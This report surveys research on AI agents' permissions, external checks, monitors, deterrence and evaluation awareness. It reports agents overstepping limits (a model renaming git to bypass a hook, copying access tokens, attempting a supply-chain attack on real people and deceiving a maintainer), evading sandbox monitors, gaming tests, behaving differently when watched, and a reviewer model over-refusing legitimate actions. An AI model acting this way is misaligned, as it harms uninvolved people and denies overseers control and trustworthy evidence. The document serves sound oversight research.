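Anthropic and OpenAI have found similar behaviour in real use by monitoring their own internal traffic. Lim and Neo cite a case in which Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 called git under another name to get round a security hook that blocked it. Anthropic describes such attempts as rare. OpenAI found that GPT-5.6 Sol, asked only to keep a job alive, had copied access tokens to another machine to restart the job after it stalled.

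### The same limits with and without an outside check

Celebi compared limits written in the prompt with checks outside the model, using the same 54 scenarios for both, with four models and 7,427 trials in total. In the prompt-only condition, the instructions listed the tools the agent was authorised to use, and nothing else restricted it. In another condition, a program checked each call against a written policy before the call ran, taking the agent's earlier calls into account.

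Some scenarios were ordinary requests, some contained an open attack, and some applied what Celebi calls ambient pressure, such as a remark that the user had already approved something. Under ambient pressure, agents with only written limits made unauthorised calls in 18.3% of trials. The average hides large differences:

| Model | Unauthorised calls, written limits only | Unauthorised calls, external check |
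|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 1.0% | 0% |
| GLM-5 | 15.8% | 0% |
| Kimi-K2.5 | 30.8% | 0% |
| MiniMax-M2.5 | 40.0% | 0% |

Open attacks succeeded much less often, in 1.7% of trials, probably because the models recognised them. AuthorizationBench found the same pattern with quite different tasks, which makes it more credible that models find ordinary pressure harder to resist than open attacks.

Celebi works at Plaw, Inc. and built Veto, the system that supplied the external check, so there is a commercial interest in showing that such checks are necessary. But the zeros in the last column were predictable without an experiment, because a program that correctly refuses every call outside a policy lets none through. Celebi acknowledges that any other result would have indicated a bug. The zeros also depend on the policy being right.

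The prompt-only figures are more informative, but Celebi's interest matters more for them because Celebi also designed the scenarios. The tools were simulated, and a trial counted as a violation if the model proposed a forbidden call. The scenarios and code are public, so others can check them.

A simpler filter, which blocked calls to tools with forbidden words in their names, did little better than no check. It still allowed violations in 16.0% of trials under ambient pressure because it didn't check the calls' arguments. No violations got through when a second copy of GPT-5.4 judged each call, but it judged only GPT-5.4's own calls, which included very few violations to catch.

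### Whether a trained disposition counts as enforcement

Some of these results are reasonable evidence that training could eventually replace outside checks. GPT-5.4 almost always kept to a written limit under pressure, and two models obeyed a written rule in all 100 sessions. Yang and colleagues found that further training substantially reduced unnecessary use of powerful tools with little loss of general ability. Outside checks can also fail. When a language model wrote the rules for Progent, the system described earlier that checks every tool call, 1.0% of attacks still succeeded. A sufficiently reliable model might breach its limits less often than people set up a token incorrectly.

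Celebi replies that a 1% rate would still produce thousands of unauthorised acts over millions of calls, and that the rate could rise with the next update or a cleverer framing. The point about scale is somewhat overstated, because the 1% comes from scenarios designed to tempt the model, and most calls don't tempt it. The point about updates is stronger, because a company that switches to a cheaper model may see the rate rise from 1% to 40% without changing its instructions, while an access token's scope stays the same whichever model uses it.

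The good results also come from narrow tests. If no breaches occur in 100 sessions, the true rate could still be as high as about 3%. GPT-5.6 Terra always obeyed the rule about locked files, but without the rule it bypassed the lock more often than either of the other models. On AuthorizationBench, all four models, including GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Sonnet 5, overstepped their permissions in 15% to 24% of runs. These studies also mostly compare different developers' models at one time, so they provide little evidence of how fast models' compliance is improving.

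A good disposition can also fail without any fault in the model. An agent that always obeyed its instructions could still have deleted Yue's email if the summary had left out the instruction. A model that learned to ask before any irreversible act would do better in such cases, but it would also interrupt users who had already given permission. A fixed check can have gaps too, but they stay in the same place, where people can find and close them. A gap in a disposition may appear only with certain wordings, which an attacker can keep searching for.

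Training therefore doesn't make a permission self-enforcing in the sense used here, which requires that somebody has limited what the agent can do. A thoroughly obedient model with a token that deletes mail can still delete mail, just as a thoroughly honest clerk with the key to the safe can still steal. Obedience makes the act unlikely, but the owner has to estimate how unlikely from past conduct. Whether the prospect of being watched or penalised would lower the odds further is a separate question.

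Checks can't fully enforce some permissions, so these still depend partly on the model's dispositions. A user who wants an agent to delete only newsletters, for example, has to rely partly on the model's judgement of what counts as a newsletter. How reliable that judgement must be depends on how much harm a mistake would do. An agent that breached its limits in only 3% of tasks would have about a 26% chance of at least one breach in ten independent tasks. A user might accept that risk for an agent that can only move messages to the trash, but it would be too high for one that can delete them permanently.

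## Whether being watched or penalised changes what agents do

Suppose an inbox assistant has a token for the full mailbox, and the only safeguard against deletion is a written instruction. Its user might add monitoring to make up for the missing check. A monitor could *block* a deletion before it takes effect, or the prospect of a penalty could *deter* the agent from trying. The agent might also follow its instructions because something in its context indicates that someone is watching, even if there is no prospect of a penalty.

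A camera over a shop door can have all three effects on people, so a shopkeeper seldom needs to know which one is working. The distinction matters more with AI agents, because blocking can work on an agent that responds to neither penalties nor observers, while the effects of penalties and observation depend on how a particular model responds to a particular piece of text.

### Monitors that step in

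*Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026), a technical report from the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI), describes monitors that block an agent's actions before they cause harm. The monitor is often a second language model that reads the agent's tool calls, written reasoning or both. AISI's *The monitorability of frontier AI systems* (2026) explains that a detection can trigger an automatic safeguard or a human review.

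An agent may get past such a monitor because the monitor, unlike a token check, has to recognise a bad act. AISI had models try to leave a simulated sandbox, an isolated environment that limits what they can reach, while a monitor read their actions but not their reasoning. In the weakest sandbox, 45% of Claude Mythos 5.2's attempts succeeded without an alarm, compared with under 15% for earlier models, according to 凤凰网's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese news report on the research. That figure excludes the 64% of runs in which the model refused to try, and AISI tested a pre-release version with its safeguards switched off. The monitor caught nearly all the escapes that needed the most complex steps.

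### A fine that works like a price

The standard economic account of deterrence, which Gary Becker formalised in 1968, predicts that people obey a rule when the expected penalty exceeds what they would gain by breaking it. If *p* is the chance of a penalty, *F* its size and *G* the gain, breaking the rule pays when

*p* × *F* < *G*

In *Why Do AI Agents Break Rules?* (August 2026), Okamoto, Erol and Erol tested whether being watched or penalised changed what twelve models did. Most were open-weight models of the kind companies adapt for their own use. Each model played Penny, a purchasing assistant in a simulated company's Slack workspace, with instructions to keep costs down and deliveries prompt. Penny had to recommend one of five suppliers of toner cartridges. In the strictest version of the prompt, a state regulation required suppliers to hold ISO 14001, an environmental certificate,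 for purchases over $1,000. The cheapest certified supplier charged $5,200, while the cheapest uncertified supplier charged $2,800, delivered sooner and offered better quality.

Breaking the rule therefore saved the company $2,400. Some prompts also described an unlikely audit and a $2,400 fine, so the expected fine was less than the saving. Others described a likely audit and a $7,200 fine, which made obeying the rule cheaper if the chance of a fine was above one in three.

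The table gives the share of trials in which each model chose a certified supplier when the prompt stated the rule as a command:

| Model | No fine mentioned | Small, unlikely fine |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 100% | 34% |
| Gemma 4 31B | 100% | 48% |
| GLM 4.7 Flash | 83% | 62% |
| Mistral Small 3.2 | 96% | 84% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 100% | 88% |
| Kimi K2.5 | 100% | 93% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 100% | 96% |
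| GPT-OSS-120B, Qwen 3.5 Flash, Nemotron 3 Super, MiniMax M2.7, Grok 4.1 Fast | 100% | 100% |

With the large fine, Gemini 3 Flash went back to 100%.

Okamoto and colleagues compare this with a 2000 study of daycare centres by Gneezy and Rustichini. When the centres began fining parents who collected their children late, more parents came late. Parents appeared to treat the fine as the price of extra time, where before they had treated lateness as something they shouldn't do.

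Becker's account can't easily explain why compliance fell when the prompt mentioned a fine. It predicts the lowest compliance when no fine is mentioned, yet nearly every model complied in every trial under that condition. Mentioning the fine seems to have led the models to weigh the penalty against the benefit of breaking the rule, instead of treating the rule as a prohibition. But the experiment doesn't rule out that the models responded to expected penalties all along. A model may respond to a legal requirement as if breaking it carried a large penalty, then comply less once the prompt indicates that the penalty is small.

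The effect is also less general than Okamoto and colleagues suggest. They write that penalty information substantially reduced compliance in all the models, but five of the twelve didn't change at all under a command. Each figure in the table comes from at most 25 trials and has an uncertainty range roughly 20 percentage points wide, so the falls of a few points could be chance, though the falls for Gemini and Gemma are too large for that. More models responded to the penalty when the wording was softer. When the prompt only announced that the state had enacted a regulation, the small fine reduced compliance from 60% to 8% in Grok 4.1 Fast and from 81% to 50% in Nemotron 3 Super.

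Across all combinations of wording and fine, compliance ranged from 43.5% to 89.5% depending on the model. In a third of the combinations, the prompt stated that certification was not mandatory, so an agent that chose the cheap supplier broke no rule. The figures therefore don't measure how often agents obeyed the law.

Some information about enforcement increased compliance. When the prompt mentioned that another company had been fined, compliance under the small fine rose from 8% to 92% for Grok and from 12% to 80% for Gemini. It barely changed for GLM, the least compliant model. Grok and Nemotron complied less when the prompt mentioned that another company had escaped an audit. So a penalty can deter some models when it seems likely, which is roughly what criminologists find with people. But a user's deadline outweighed nearly everything else. With the softer wording and the small fine,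 no model's compliance exceeded 9% when the request was urgent. Adding an instruction to follow all laws whatever the user asked restored full compliance in only one model, Qwen 3.5 Flash.

Asking Penny to double-check, a much milder intervention than a fine, also had some effect. When the employee replied with this request, the models usually kept a compliant recommendation and often corrected a non-compliant one. GLM was again an exception. This works only if someone is there to ask before anyone places the order.

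A company that wants an agent to follow a rule should probably state it as a command and leave out the size of the fine. Okamoto and colleagues recommend this for models such as Gemini and Gemma. This is unusual for a deterrent, since legislators publish penalties so that people will know about them.

### Punishment in a simulated town

The models only read about a fine on Penny's company. Hyland-Wood, Robinson and Ewin (2026), in *Guardrails Between Agents*, published at the end of November, imposed penalties on agents and recorded what they did afterwards. They rebuilt Emergence World, a simulated town in which ten agents live, work, vote and can commit crimes. In the original, a population of Grok agents turned violent and died out within four days, so they used a Grok model for every agent as a hard test.

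Each agent had its own written profile and acted once per game hour, choosing from 39 tools. Four of these were crimes: punching, intimidating, stealing and setting fire to buildings. The studies had 79 main runs, each lasting two or three game days.

In 18 runs, a strict rule refused all four crime tools before a call could take effect. It refused 341 attempts, and no crime took place. This is regimentation, so the absence of crime follows from the design, as do the zeros in Celebi's comparison of written limits with outside checks. The refusals are more informative because they show that agents kept trying. In a variant that allowed a limited number of each crime, agents in one run used up their allowance of intimidation and moved on to punching.

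Recording the agents' actions without blocking or punishing any of them made no clear difference to how many crimes they committed. Three runs in which the software signed every action into a permanent log averaged 8.7 crimes, compared with 12.3 in three runs without the log. Individual runs ranged from 0 to 33 crimes, so the gap is little evidence that logging had an effect.

Other runs relied on punishing crimes instead of blocking them. A victim or witness could report a crime, and if the report was proven, the offender lost Influence, a score that set how much an agent earned from work. At first agents could report only at the police station, and few went there. Over five runs of each kind, agents committed 267 crimes when proof depended on witnesses and 260 when it came from the signed log, compared with 191 when there were no sanctions.

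Hyland-Wood and colleagues then let agents report crimes from anywhere, and the share of crimes that agents reported rose to about a third. Agents now received 57 sanctions, enough for a fairer test of whether penalties change behaviour. One agent, Anchor, received 54 of them and kept committing crimes. The sanctioned agent committed another crime after 49 of the 57 sanctions, and the median time between a sanction and the same agent's next crime was one game hour. Seven of the remaining eight sanctions came in the last two hours of a run, when there was little time left to offend. Reporting also carried a risk, as agents committed 32 crimes against those who had reported them.

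Anchor's profile largely explains this. It instructed the agent to "manufacture productive conflict", including through physical confrontation, and in its written reasoning Anchor treated a report as more of the conflict the profile called for. A fine does little to deter an agent whose instructions make being fined desirable.

The penalties were also too weak to deter a calculating agent. By the authors' rough estimate, an intimidation gained 80 points of Influence and a proven report cost 210. With a third of crimes reported and every report proven, the expected cost was

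0.33 × 1 × 210 ≈ 69

which is less than 80. When proof depended on witnesses, who succeeded in about half of intimidation cases, it was about 34. Crime paid either way. Agents would have had to report at least 38% of intimidations, with certain proof, before it stopped paying. An agent that kept offending under these rules may have been indifferent to punishment, or may have been right about the odds, and the study can't tell these apart.

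The results for the other nine agents are weak evidence of deterrence. Together they committed 28 crimes when proof depended on witnesses and 11 when the log could prove every genuine report. But the agents had also read in their prompts, truthfully, that proof was certain with the log and only possible with witnesses. The difference could be due to the proof itself, to what the agents read about it, or, with five runs of each kind, to chance.

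Hyland-Wood and colleagues conclude that deterrence could not replace prevention in this town. That seems right for an agent like Anchor, but the test was narrow. It used one model and a single dominant offender, whose profile came from the original Emergence World and included an instruction to create conflict. The researchers also had an interest in the results, since two of them designed the protocol behind the signed log and all three designed the system of rules that refused the crimes. They limited how much that interest could affect the results by registering their hypotheses in advance and publishing the code and every run. They also cite simulations with other outcomes. In one, agents making single decisions committed fewer crimes when they perceived harsher punishments. In another, costly punishment helped a population of agents running one model keep cooperating.

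The weak results in this section concern penalties that a trained model reads about or receives during a task, such as a lost score. Suspending a credential is different because it blocks the agent from using that account again, whether or not the penalty influences its choices. Penalties during training are also different because they change the model itself before deployment.

### A monitor with its own interests

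In the last of the simulated-society studies, Hyland-Wood and colleagues asked what happens when the party doing the watching is dishonest. They divided the ten agents among three organisations. Anchor's organisation hosted the town, so it ran the check on crime tools, kept the only log and judged every report.

No crimes took place while the host was honest. The researchers then scripted it to skip the check for its own agents, delete their crimes from the log and file false reports against the other organisations' agents. Over five runs, 71 crimes got through, all by Anchor's agents. The host upheld none of the 42 complaints that agents filed, but it upheld all 55 of its own false reports, and each of these led to a sanction on an innocent agent.

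In another five runs the same cheating achieved nothing, because every organisation checked each action on a shared record and none could rule on its own agents. An honest central host had done equally well, so the shared record helped only when the host was dishonest. Because the cheating was scripted, the runs don't indicate how often real hosts would cheat, but they show that blocking and punishment can both fail without any agent defeating them if the operator of the check has a reason to ignore violations. Agents in the two honest organisations didn't compensate for this. They filed 3 complaints on the first day and 24 on the second, although none ever succeeded, and never proposed to expel an agent of the cheating organisation.

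### Sentences about being watched

Being watched might change what an agent does even when it faces no penalty. Researchers can test this easily by adding a sentence about monitoring to the prompt, but what they learn depends largely on what they measure.

Covas and Hidalgo Toledo (2026), in *AI Knows When It's Being Watched*, ran 100 debates on whether AI has consciousness, each among four copies of GPT-5.2. The prompts differed only in a notice about observation, which stated that human researchers were recording and evaluating the debate, that an automated auditor was doing so, that academics were the audience but weren't monitoring it, or that nobody was observing. The main measure was the change in the ratio of different words to total words from the first round to the last. This ratio rose by 24–25% with human monitors, 22% with the automated auditor and 18% with a passive audience.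 The agents also wrote longer messages for the passive audience.

These are differences in style. The debaters had no rule to break and no tool to misuse, so the experiment gives no evidence about whether observed agents keep to their permissions. The difference in style is also hard to interpret, because longer texts tend to repeat more words, which lowers the ratio.

Experiments that measured what agents do have had mixed results. In *Collusion Risks Among AI Reasoning Agents Justify Certification Requirements* (2026), researchers told agents in a simulated market that someone would monitor their behaviour, their thoughts or both. This generally made collusion slightly less severe. But one agent, whose prompt hinted at collusion, colluded significantly more after being told that its thoughts would be monitored, and its written reasoning looked no more suspicious than before.

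*Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, a LessWrong post from November 2026, reports a much larger effect. Its author, peralice (2026), tested two of Anthropic's models on a programming task that tempted them to cheat. When peralice added a line stating that the environment was part of a benchmark that "measures agent behaviour", Claude Fable 5.2's rate of cheating fell from 34% to 7%. The rate for its predecessor, Fable 5.1, showed no clear change, going from 57% to 53%. The test took a couple of days and covered one environment, and peralice calls the findings very tentative.

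In *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness*, OpenAI researchers Hsu and Arnesen (2026) report that simply stating that an agent was under evaluation didn't significantly change how it handled warnings, restrictions and obstacles. Describing what the evaluation measured changed the results substantially, with correct and incorrect descriptions moving them in opposite directions.

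The two findings may be compatible. The line that peralice added indicates that the test concerns behaviour, so a capable model could infer that it shouldn't cheat. If so, the model may have responded more to a hint about what the observer wanted than to being observed. A clear written rule can give the same hint without a false claim that someone is watching. In Lim and Neo's audits, such a rule stopped two of three models from bypassing a lock.

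Warning agents about monitoring could also leave less evidence for monitors that rely on the agents' written reasoning. 凤凰网 reports that in OpenAI's own tests, agents wrote noticeably less reasoning when they learned that a monitor was watching.

### Models that suspect a test

All these comparisons assume that an agent believes it is unobserved if it has read nothing about observers. That assumption has become hard to defend. AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2 December 2026) presents evidence from the institute's tests of models before release. A pre-release version of Claude Mythos 5.2 considered whether it might be in an alignment evaluation, a test of whether it behaves as its developers intend, in 96% of cases. Google's Gemini 4 Argon wrote in its reasoning that the evaluators were reading its chain of thought.

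This leaves very few cases from which to infer how the model behaves when no such thought occurs to it. Let *q* be the share of test runs in which a model considers that it may be under test, *s* its rate of forbidden acts in those runs and *u* its rate in the others. The rate that a researcher measures is

*r* = *q* × *s* + (1 − *q*) × *u*

Suppose a model suspects it is being tested in 96% of test runs and commits a forbidden act in 1% of all test runs. If it never commits the act when it suspects a test, its rate in the remaining 4% of runs is 0.01 ÷ 0.04, or 25%. But the rate could also be 1% in both kinds of run, and the overall average can't distinguish these cases.

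A model can suspect a test, dismiss the suspicion and carry on, so the 96% doesn't measure how often suspicion changed the model's conduct. Anthropic's audits of Mythos 5.2 used tools that read the model's internal states, and in 43% of transcripts they linked a belief that the situation was a test to a concrete choice. Another LessWrong user, cheema (2026), objects in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* that Anthropic gives little or no estimate of whether the belief made those choices better or worse, or by how much.

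Evidence is mixed on the common worry that models behave better in tests than in real use. In the talk *Eval Awareness is Becoming a Problem*, Hobbhahn (2025) of Apollo Research reported that covert harmful behaviour increased when researchers suppressed a model's awareness of being tested, and decreased when they induced it. Hsu and Arnesen, however, found that all six models they studied handled safety-relevant decisions less well in evaluations than in comparable real use. The gap was largest in the models that most often stated the evaluation's purpose incorrectly.

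An agent can also justify harm by believing that it is being tested. During a cybersecurity evaluation at AISI in July 2026, Claude Mythos 5 attempted a supply-chain attack (an attack through software that other people rely on) against real people who had nothing to do with the test. *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour in UK AISI's July 2026 Security Incident* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) reports simulated replays of the episode, in which the model often reasoned, on invalid grounds, that its targets were simulated. It also often attacked in situations where it answered, when asked directly, that an attack would harm real people. Järviniemi and colleagues recommend treating bad conduct in a test as important evidence of a fault even when the model reasoned that the situation was simulated.

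Good conduct in a test is weaker evidence about a model's disposition than misconduct is. If a model commits a forbidden act on AuthorizationBench, that is evidence that it is disposed to commit such acts, whether or not it suspected a test. A model that commits none may behave the same way in real use, or its good conduct may depend on suspecting a test. In most of Lim and Neo's audits the model wrote nothing about such a suspicion, but this is only partly reassuring, because a model needn't write down everything that affects its choices. AISI found that GPT-6 Astra could solve competition problems that would take a strong student about 40 minutes without writing any working, where the previous best was about six minutes.

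Researchers can make tests harder for models to recognise. In OpenAI's *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, researchers remove identifying details from real conversations with an earlier model and have the new model continue them. This should bring the rate of misbehaviour measured in tests closer to the rate in actual use, at least for the kinds of situation that have already come up.

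It is hard to convince subjects that they are unobserved by telling them so. *Explanatory Engagement Under Rare Anomalous Failure* (2026) points out that a person who is told that nobody is watching can doubt it, and that the doubt may make them either more candid or more guarded. The debaters in Covas and Hidalgo Toledo's experiment read an emphatic notice that no researcher was observing them, which may itself have raised doubt because people don't usually mention this when it is true.

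## Permitted actions the user did not want, and who catches them

Suppose the inbox user replaces the assistant's read-only token with one that can move mail to the trash, and asks the assistant to clear out old newsletters. The assistant does so, but it also trashes a shop's mailing that contained the user's only copy of a receipt. The token covered that call and no harness rule forbade it, so the checks correctly allowed an action the user didn't want.

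Tokens and deny rules restrict an agent to the actions its permissions allow. They do not stop it from taking permitted actions that the user did not mean to allow, so a person or another system has to catch those.

Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* uses the company's incident log to explain why its coding agent takes actions the user did not want. An *overeager* agent understands the goal but takes more initiative than the user would approve, for example by using a credential it happened to find. An agent can also make an honest mistake about what an action will affect. When one user said "cancel my job", the agent searched a shared cluster, picked the job with the closest name and tried to delete it. In other cases, an attacker plants text that redirects the agent.

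### The confused deputy

Security engineers use the term *confused deputy* for a program that someone tricks into misusing its own authority. Hardy's *The Confused Deputy* describes the incident behind the name, which happened at Tymshare, a company that sold time on shared computers. Customers could run a compiler, a program that translates code, and name a file to receive its debugging output. The compiler also kept usage statistics in its home directory, so the operating system let it write to any file there, including the company's billing records. When a customer named the billing file as the destination for the debugging output, the compiler overwrote the records.

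The operating system made no mistake, because the compiler was allowed to write there. According to Hardy, the problem was that the compiler had authority from two sources, its own and the customer's, and no way to state which it was using. He proposed that each request carry its own authority. The customer would give the compiler a *capability* instead of a file name. A capability is a reference that both identifies a file and authorises writing to it. A customer who had no capability for the billing file could not have passed one to the compiler.

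This remedy works for an agent if the user can pick out the objects in advance. An assistant with capabilities for only forty particular newsletters couldn't have touched the receipt. But the user wanted the assistant to choose the messages.

An agent is easier to confuse than a compiler because it takes both its instructions and its data as text. Surapani and colleagues describe a user who authorises an agent to summarise the invoices in an inbox, where one message asks for a payment. The agent passes the request, but not the read-only limit, to a second agent that handles finance, and the second agent calls the payment tool with a valid credential. *Delegation Without Trust* (2026) summarises the problem: "The agent is authorized; the use is not intended." The payment service can verify who is calling, but it can't tell from the request that a stranger's email prompted it.

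Some of these cases need only a better rule. *Capability Gates Are Not Authorization*, the audit of agent frameworks mentioned earlier, includes a test in which the model called a tool to redirect a merchant's payouts to an attacker's account. LangChain, a widely used framework, carried out the call because the tool was available and the account number was in a valid format. A check against a list of verified accounts blocked the same call. Such a list works because a merchant has few payout accounts and knows them all beforehand.

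*DelegateGuard* (2026) goes further and makes purpose part of the grant. Trusted software turns the user's authorisation into limits on purpose, kinds of data, operations and where data may go. When an agent delegates, it can narrow these limits but not widen them. If the grant had been for summarising invoices, the finance agent could not have paid anyone. But the check compares a request with limits set in advance, so it can catch an unwanted action only if those limits exclude it.

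### Lacking a power and misusing one

The law also separates these two failures. A will with only one witness is invalid because the person making it didn't meet the conditions of the power, whereas a company director may meet every condition of a power and still use it for the wrong reason. The UK's Companies Act 2006, quoted in UKSC Blog's *Eclairs Group Ltd & Anor v JKX Oil & Gas plc* (2015), requires a director to "only exercise powers for the purposes for which they are conferred".

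In that case, JKX's articles of association let its board restrict a shareholder's shares if the shareholder failed to comply with a formal request for information. The board had grounds to use this power, but used it mainly to influence the outcome of shareholder votes. The UK Supreme Court held that the directors had acted for an improper purpose, so the restrictions were invalid. Osborne Clarke's *UK Supreme Court rules on the duty of directors to exercise powers* (2015) quotes the court describing such abuse as acts "within its scope but done for an improper purpose". The test is subjective because it depends on what the directors had in mind.

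This weakens the argument from wills to tool scopes. Nobody could have found the fault by comparing the board's resolution with the article that authorised it. The shareholders had to go to court, and judges had to examine the directors' reasons afterwards. Walker Morris' *Directors' powers* (2016) notes that the purposes of a power usually go unstated, so directors have to infer them from the problem the provision addresses and the business context. An agent has to infer the purpose of an instruction like "clear out old newsletters" in much the same way.

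The parallel is closest for a confused deputy, which uses the principal's authority for somebody else's purpose, and looser for an overeager agent. The assistant that trashed the receipt was pursuing the user's own purpose, a tidy inbox, so it would have passed a test of its motives. In such cases it is more useful to compare the act with what the principal would have accepted.

### Why a finer scope cannot close the gap

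A narrower grant often helps. If Gmail let users limit a token by sender, the user could confine the assistant to the addresses that send newsletters, and most of the inbox would be safe. The receipt would still be at risk, because it came from one of those addresses.

Adding more conditions doesn't solve the problem when the same call is right in one situation and wrong in another. Suppose a mailing contains a discount code. Moving it to the trash is welcome after the user has spent the code and unwelcome before, although the tool, the message and the token are the same both times. Write *x* for a request, *k* for the context and *w*(*x*, *k*) for whether the principal wants the request carried out. A check that looks only at the request computes some function *c*(*x*). If there are two contexts with

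*w*(*x*, *k*₁) ≠ *w*(*x*, *k*₂)

then *c*(*x*) is wrong in one of them, however carefully someone wrote the rule.

The designer can include some of the context in the check, such as whether the user has opened the message. That helps with features that somebody anticipated and software can read, but not with facts only the user knows, such as a plan to return the item next week. The designer can always avoid the error by refusing every doubtful call, but then the assistant stops clearing newsletters.

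### An incident inside the sandbox

The July 2026 incident at AISI shows how much harm a system's permissions can allow. According to AISI's *Incident Report* (2026), the institute ran a cybersecurity challenge 122 times, using seven models and two versions of the simulated network they were supposed to attack. In 10 of the runs, agents took 19 unsanctioned actions aimed at real people and organisations on the live internet. In the most serious sequence, an agent tried to get malicious code into a public open-source project and deceive its maintainers. A maintainer recognised the code as malicious and rejected it, and AISI found no resulting real-world harm.

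No agent broke out of the sandbox or attacked AISI's systems. AISI had opened internet access so that agents could download tools, and had switched off the developers' misuse filters to measure what the models could do. It hadn't told the agents not to use the internet for other things or not to deceive people, because it didn't think models with alignment training needed such instructions. In some runs, an error in the prompt also made the task look impossible to solve legitimately. But AISI notes that agents sometimes behaved this way even when they had what they needed to solve the task as intended.

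Claude Mythos 5 accounted for 17 of the 19 actions and GPT-5.6 Sol for the other 2, which came from a single run. Mythos 5 overstepped in 9 of its 43 runs, or about 21%. This should not be treated as a general rate, because the runs were not independent. Most of the actions belonged to one sustained effort, and some later agents found and reused what an earlier one had left online.

In the opinion piece *AI agents don't have to break security controls to go rogue*, Bhushan (2026) distinguishes such an authority failure, in which an agent goes beyond its task using access it already has, from a containment failure, in which an agent defeats the controls around it. The distinction is useful, but the case is weaker evidence for the limits of fixed checks than it might seem, because a short list of permitted sites would probably have blocked much of what happened. The grant was far wider than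 the task required, as many grants are. AISI already used fine-grained network controls in all its other evaluations and is now adding them to this kind.

The actions began on 25 July, and AISI discovered them on the morning of 28 July, when general security monitoring flagged unusual data leaving a test system. Staff stopped every run within an hour of the alert. AISI had no monitoring designed to watch the evaluation as it ran, and it acknowledges that in several cases human vigilance made the difference between failure and success. The maintainer who refused the code had no part in the test and no reason to expect an AI agent.

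### Asking the user each time

The user is the obvious person to judge what they wanted, and many harnesses prompt the user for approval before each risky action. Anthropic reported that Claude Code users approved 93% of these prompts. By August 2026 the figure was 97%, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026).

Most permission requests are for routine commands, so even a perfectly attentive user would approve nearly all of them, and a high approval rate alone doesn't show that people are careless. Better evidence comes from an experiment that Anthropic commissioned with 1,053 paid testers. Partway through a coding session, the researchers replaced the text of one permission request with a clearly dangerous command. The testers refused it in 143 cases (13.6%). The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more requests, as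 one would expect from fatigue.

Anthropic's automated reviewer blocked 937 of the same commands, or 89%. People caught only 6 that the reviewer missed, so requiring both to approve would have stopped few more commands than the reviewer alone.

Anthropic was promoting the automated reviewer at the time, so it had an interest in this result. The testers also worked in a test environment, where a destroyed file had no consequences for them, and developers may be more careful with their own code. But the gap between 13.6% and 89% is large, and the decline over a session doesn't depend on the comparison with Anthropic's product.

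People seem to pay more attention to requests they can assess. Claude Code users rejected 39% of the agent's plans, compared with 3% of individual permission requests. This may be partly because plans need changes more often. But a plan also describes what the agent intends to achieve, whereas someone reading a shell command sees only one step and has to work out its consequence.

Frequent permission requests can also lead users to grant broader permissions. As of June 2026, about half of the active users of Claude Code's command-line version had written rules that let some shell commands run without asking, and many of these rules were broad enough to allow nearly anything. A quarter of interactive sessions started with permission requests switched off. OpenAI researchers found the same habit among their colleagues. A sizable minority allowed every command beginning with "python", which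 is enough to run any Python program (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026, *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight*).

Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Let the Agent Do It?*, interviewed 18 software practitioners and surveyed another 115 about how they handle these requests. They found that decisions depended on the action's risk, whether it fitted the task and where the agent was running. They advise designers not to treat repeated approval as a stable preference, since users may only be tired. They also suggest letting users distinguish between refusing one action and ruling out a whole approach. Otherwise, an assistant refused permission to delete one message could reasonably try to delete the next.

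### Automated reviewers

Anthropic and OpenAI now offer a second model, itself a form of external monitoring, that answers these requests in the user's place.

In the version Anthropic first described, Claude Code's reviewer reads the user's messages and the agent's tool calls. The harness withholds the agent's prose so that the agent can't persuade the reviewer to make a bad decision, and it withholds tool outputs because they may contain planted instructions. A quick first pass blocks anything doubtful, and a slower second pass reconsiders what the first blocked.

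In Anthropic's tests, the reviewer wrongly blocked 0.4% of 10,000 ordinary calls by the company's staff and let through 17% of 52 overeager actions from real sessions. With so few overeager actions, the true miss rate could be from about 9% to 30%. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the reviewer identified the danger but wrongly concluded that the user's consent covered it. For example, after a user said "Clean up the PR", meaning a proposed code change, the agent overwrote the branch's history, and the reviewer treated the request as permission for that step.

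OpenAI's equivalent for its coding agent, Codex, approved 99.1% of the real requests it received and denied 90.3% of synthetic overeager actions, according to Trębacz and colleagues. In their illustration of 10,000 actions, 9,280 stay inside the sandbox and run without review. The reviewer considers the other 720 and refuses 7, and in 4 of those 7 cases the agent finds a safer way to continue. OpenAI's documentation, *Auto-review*, states that the reviewer "only evaluates actions that ask to cross a boundary", so it does not check whether the agent is deleting the wrong file within its own workspace.

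Independent tests have produced much worse figures. Yang, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Explicit Authorization Scope Improves LLM-Based Permission Checking in Coding Agents*, ran Claude Code, Codex and Alibaba's Qwen Code on 128 tasks such as cancelling jobs and deleting old files. Claude Code's reviewer approved 54% of the actions that fell outside the benchmark's limits, Codex's approved 93% and Qwen Code's approved 80%. The reviewers also blocked some legitimate actions, and the researchers found no statistically significant evidence that any of them could tell legitimate actions from those outside the limits.

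The agents exceeded the limits mostly because nobody had stated them. In one task, the user asked the agent to delete stale files from a range of experiments. The benchmark counted a deletion as permitted only if the file belonged to the user, but the request didn't mention ownership. Of the 143 actions outside the limits, 132 broke only rules that appeared neither in the request nor in anything the agent had read. A careful human reviewer with the same information could have made the same mistakes.

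Yang and colleagues then added one sentence to each request, stating which environment, owner and component the agent could touch, and had the reviewers judge the same actions again:

| Reviewer | Unauthorised actions approved, original request | With the limits stated | Authorised actions blocked, original request | With the limits stated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | 67% | 8% | 42% | 2% |
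| Codex | 92% | 20–26% | 10% | 3% |
| Qwen Code | 80% | 20% | 29% | 2% |

Both kinds of error fell, so the sentence did more than make the reviewers stricter. The agents also behaved better, proposing no unauthorised actions in 384 runs when they attempted all the tasks again with the limits stated.

Using a stronger reviewer model from the same company did not make up for the missing sentence. The miss rate did not fall for Codex or Qwen Code. It fell sharply for Claude Code, but only because the stronger model refused to answer in the second pass, which Claude Code treats as a block. As a result, Claude Code also blocked 134 of 224 legitimate actions in another set of tasks, up from 23.

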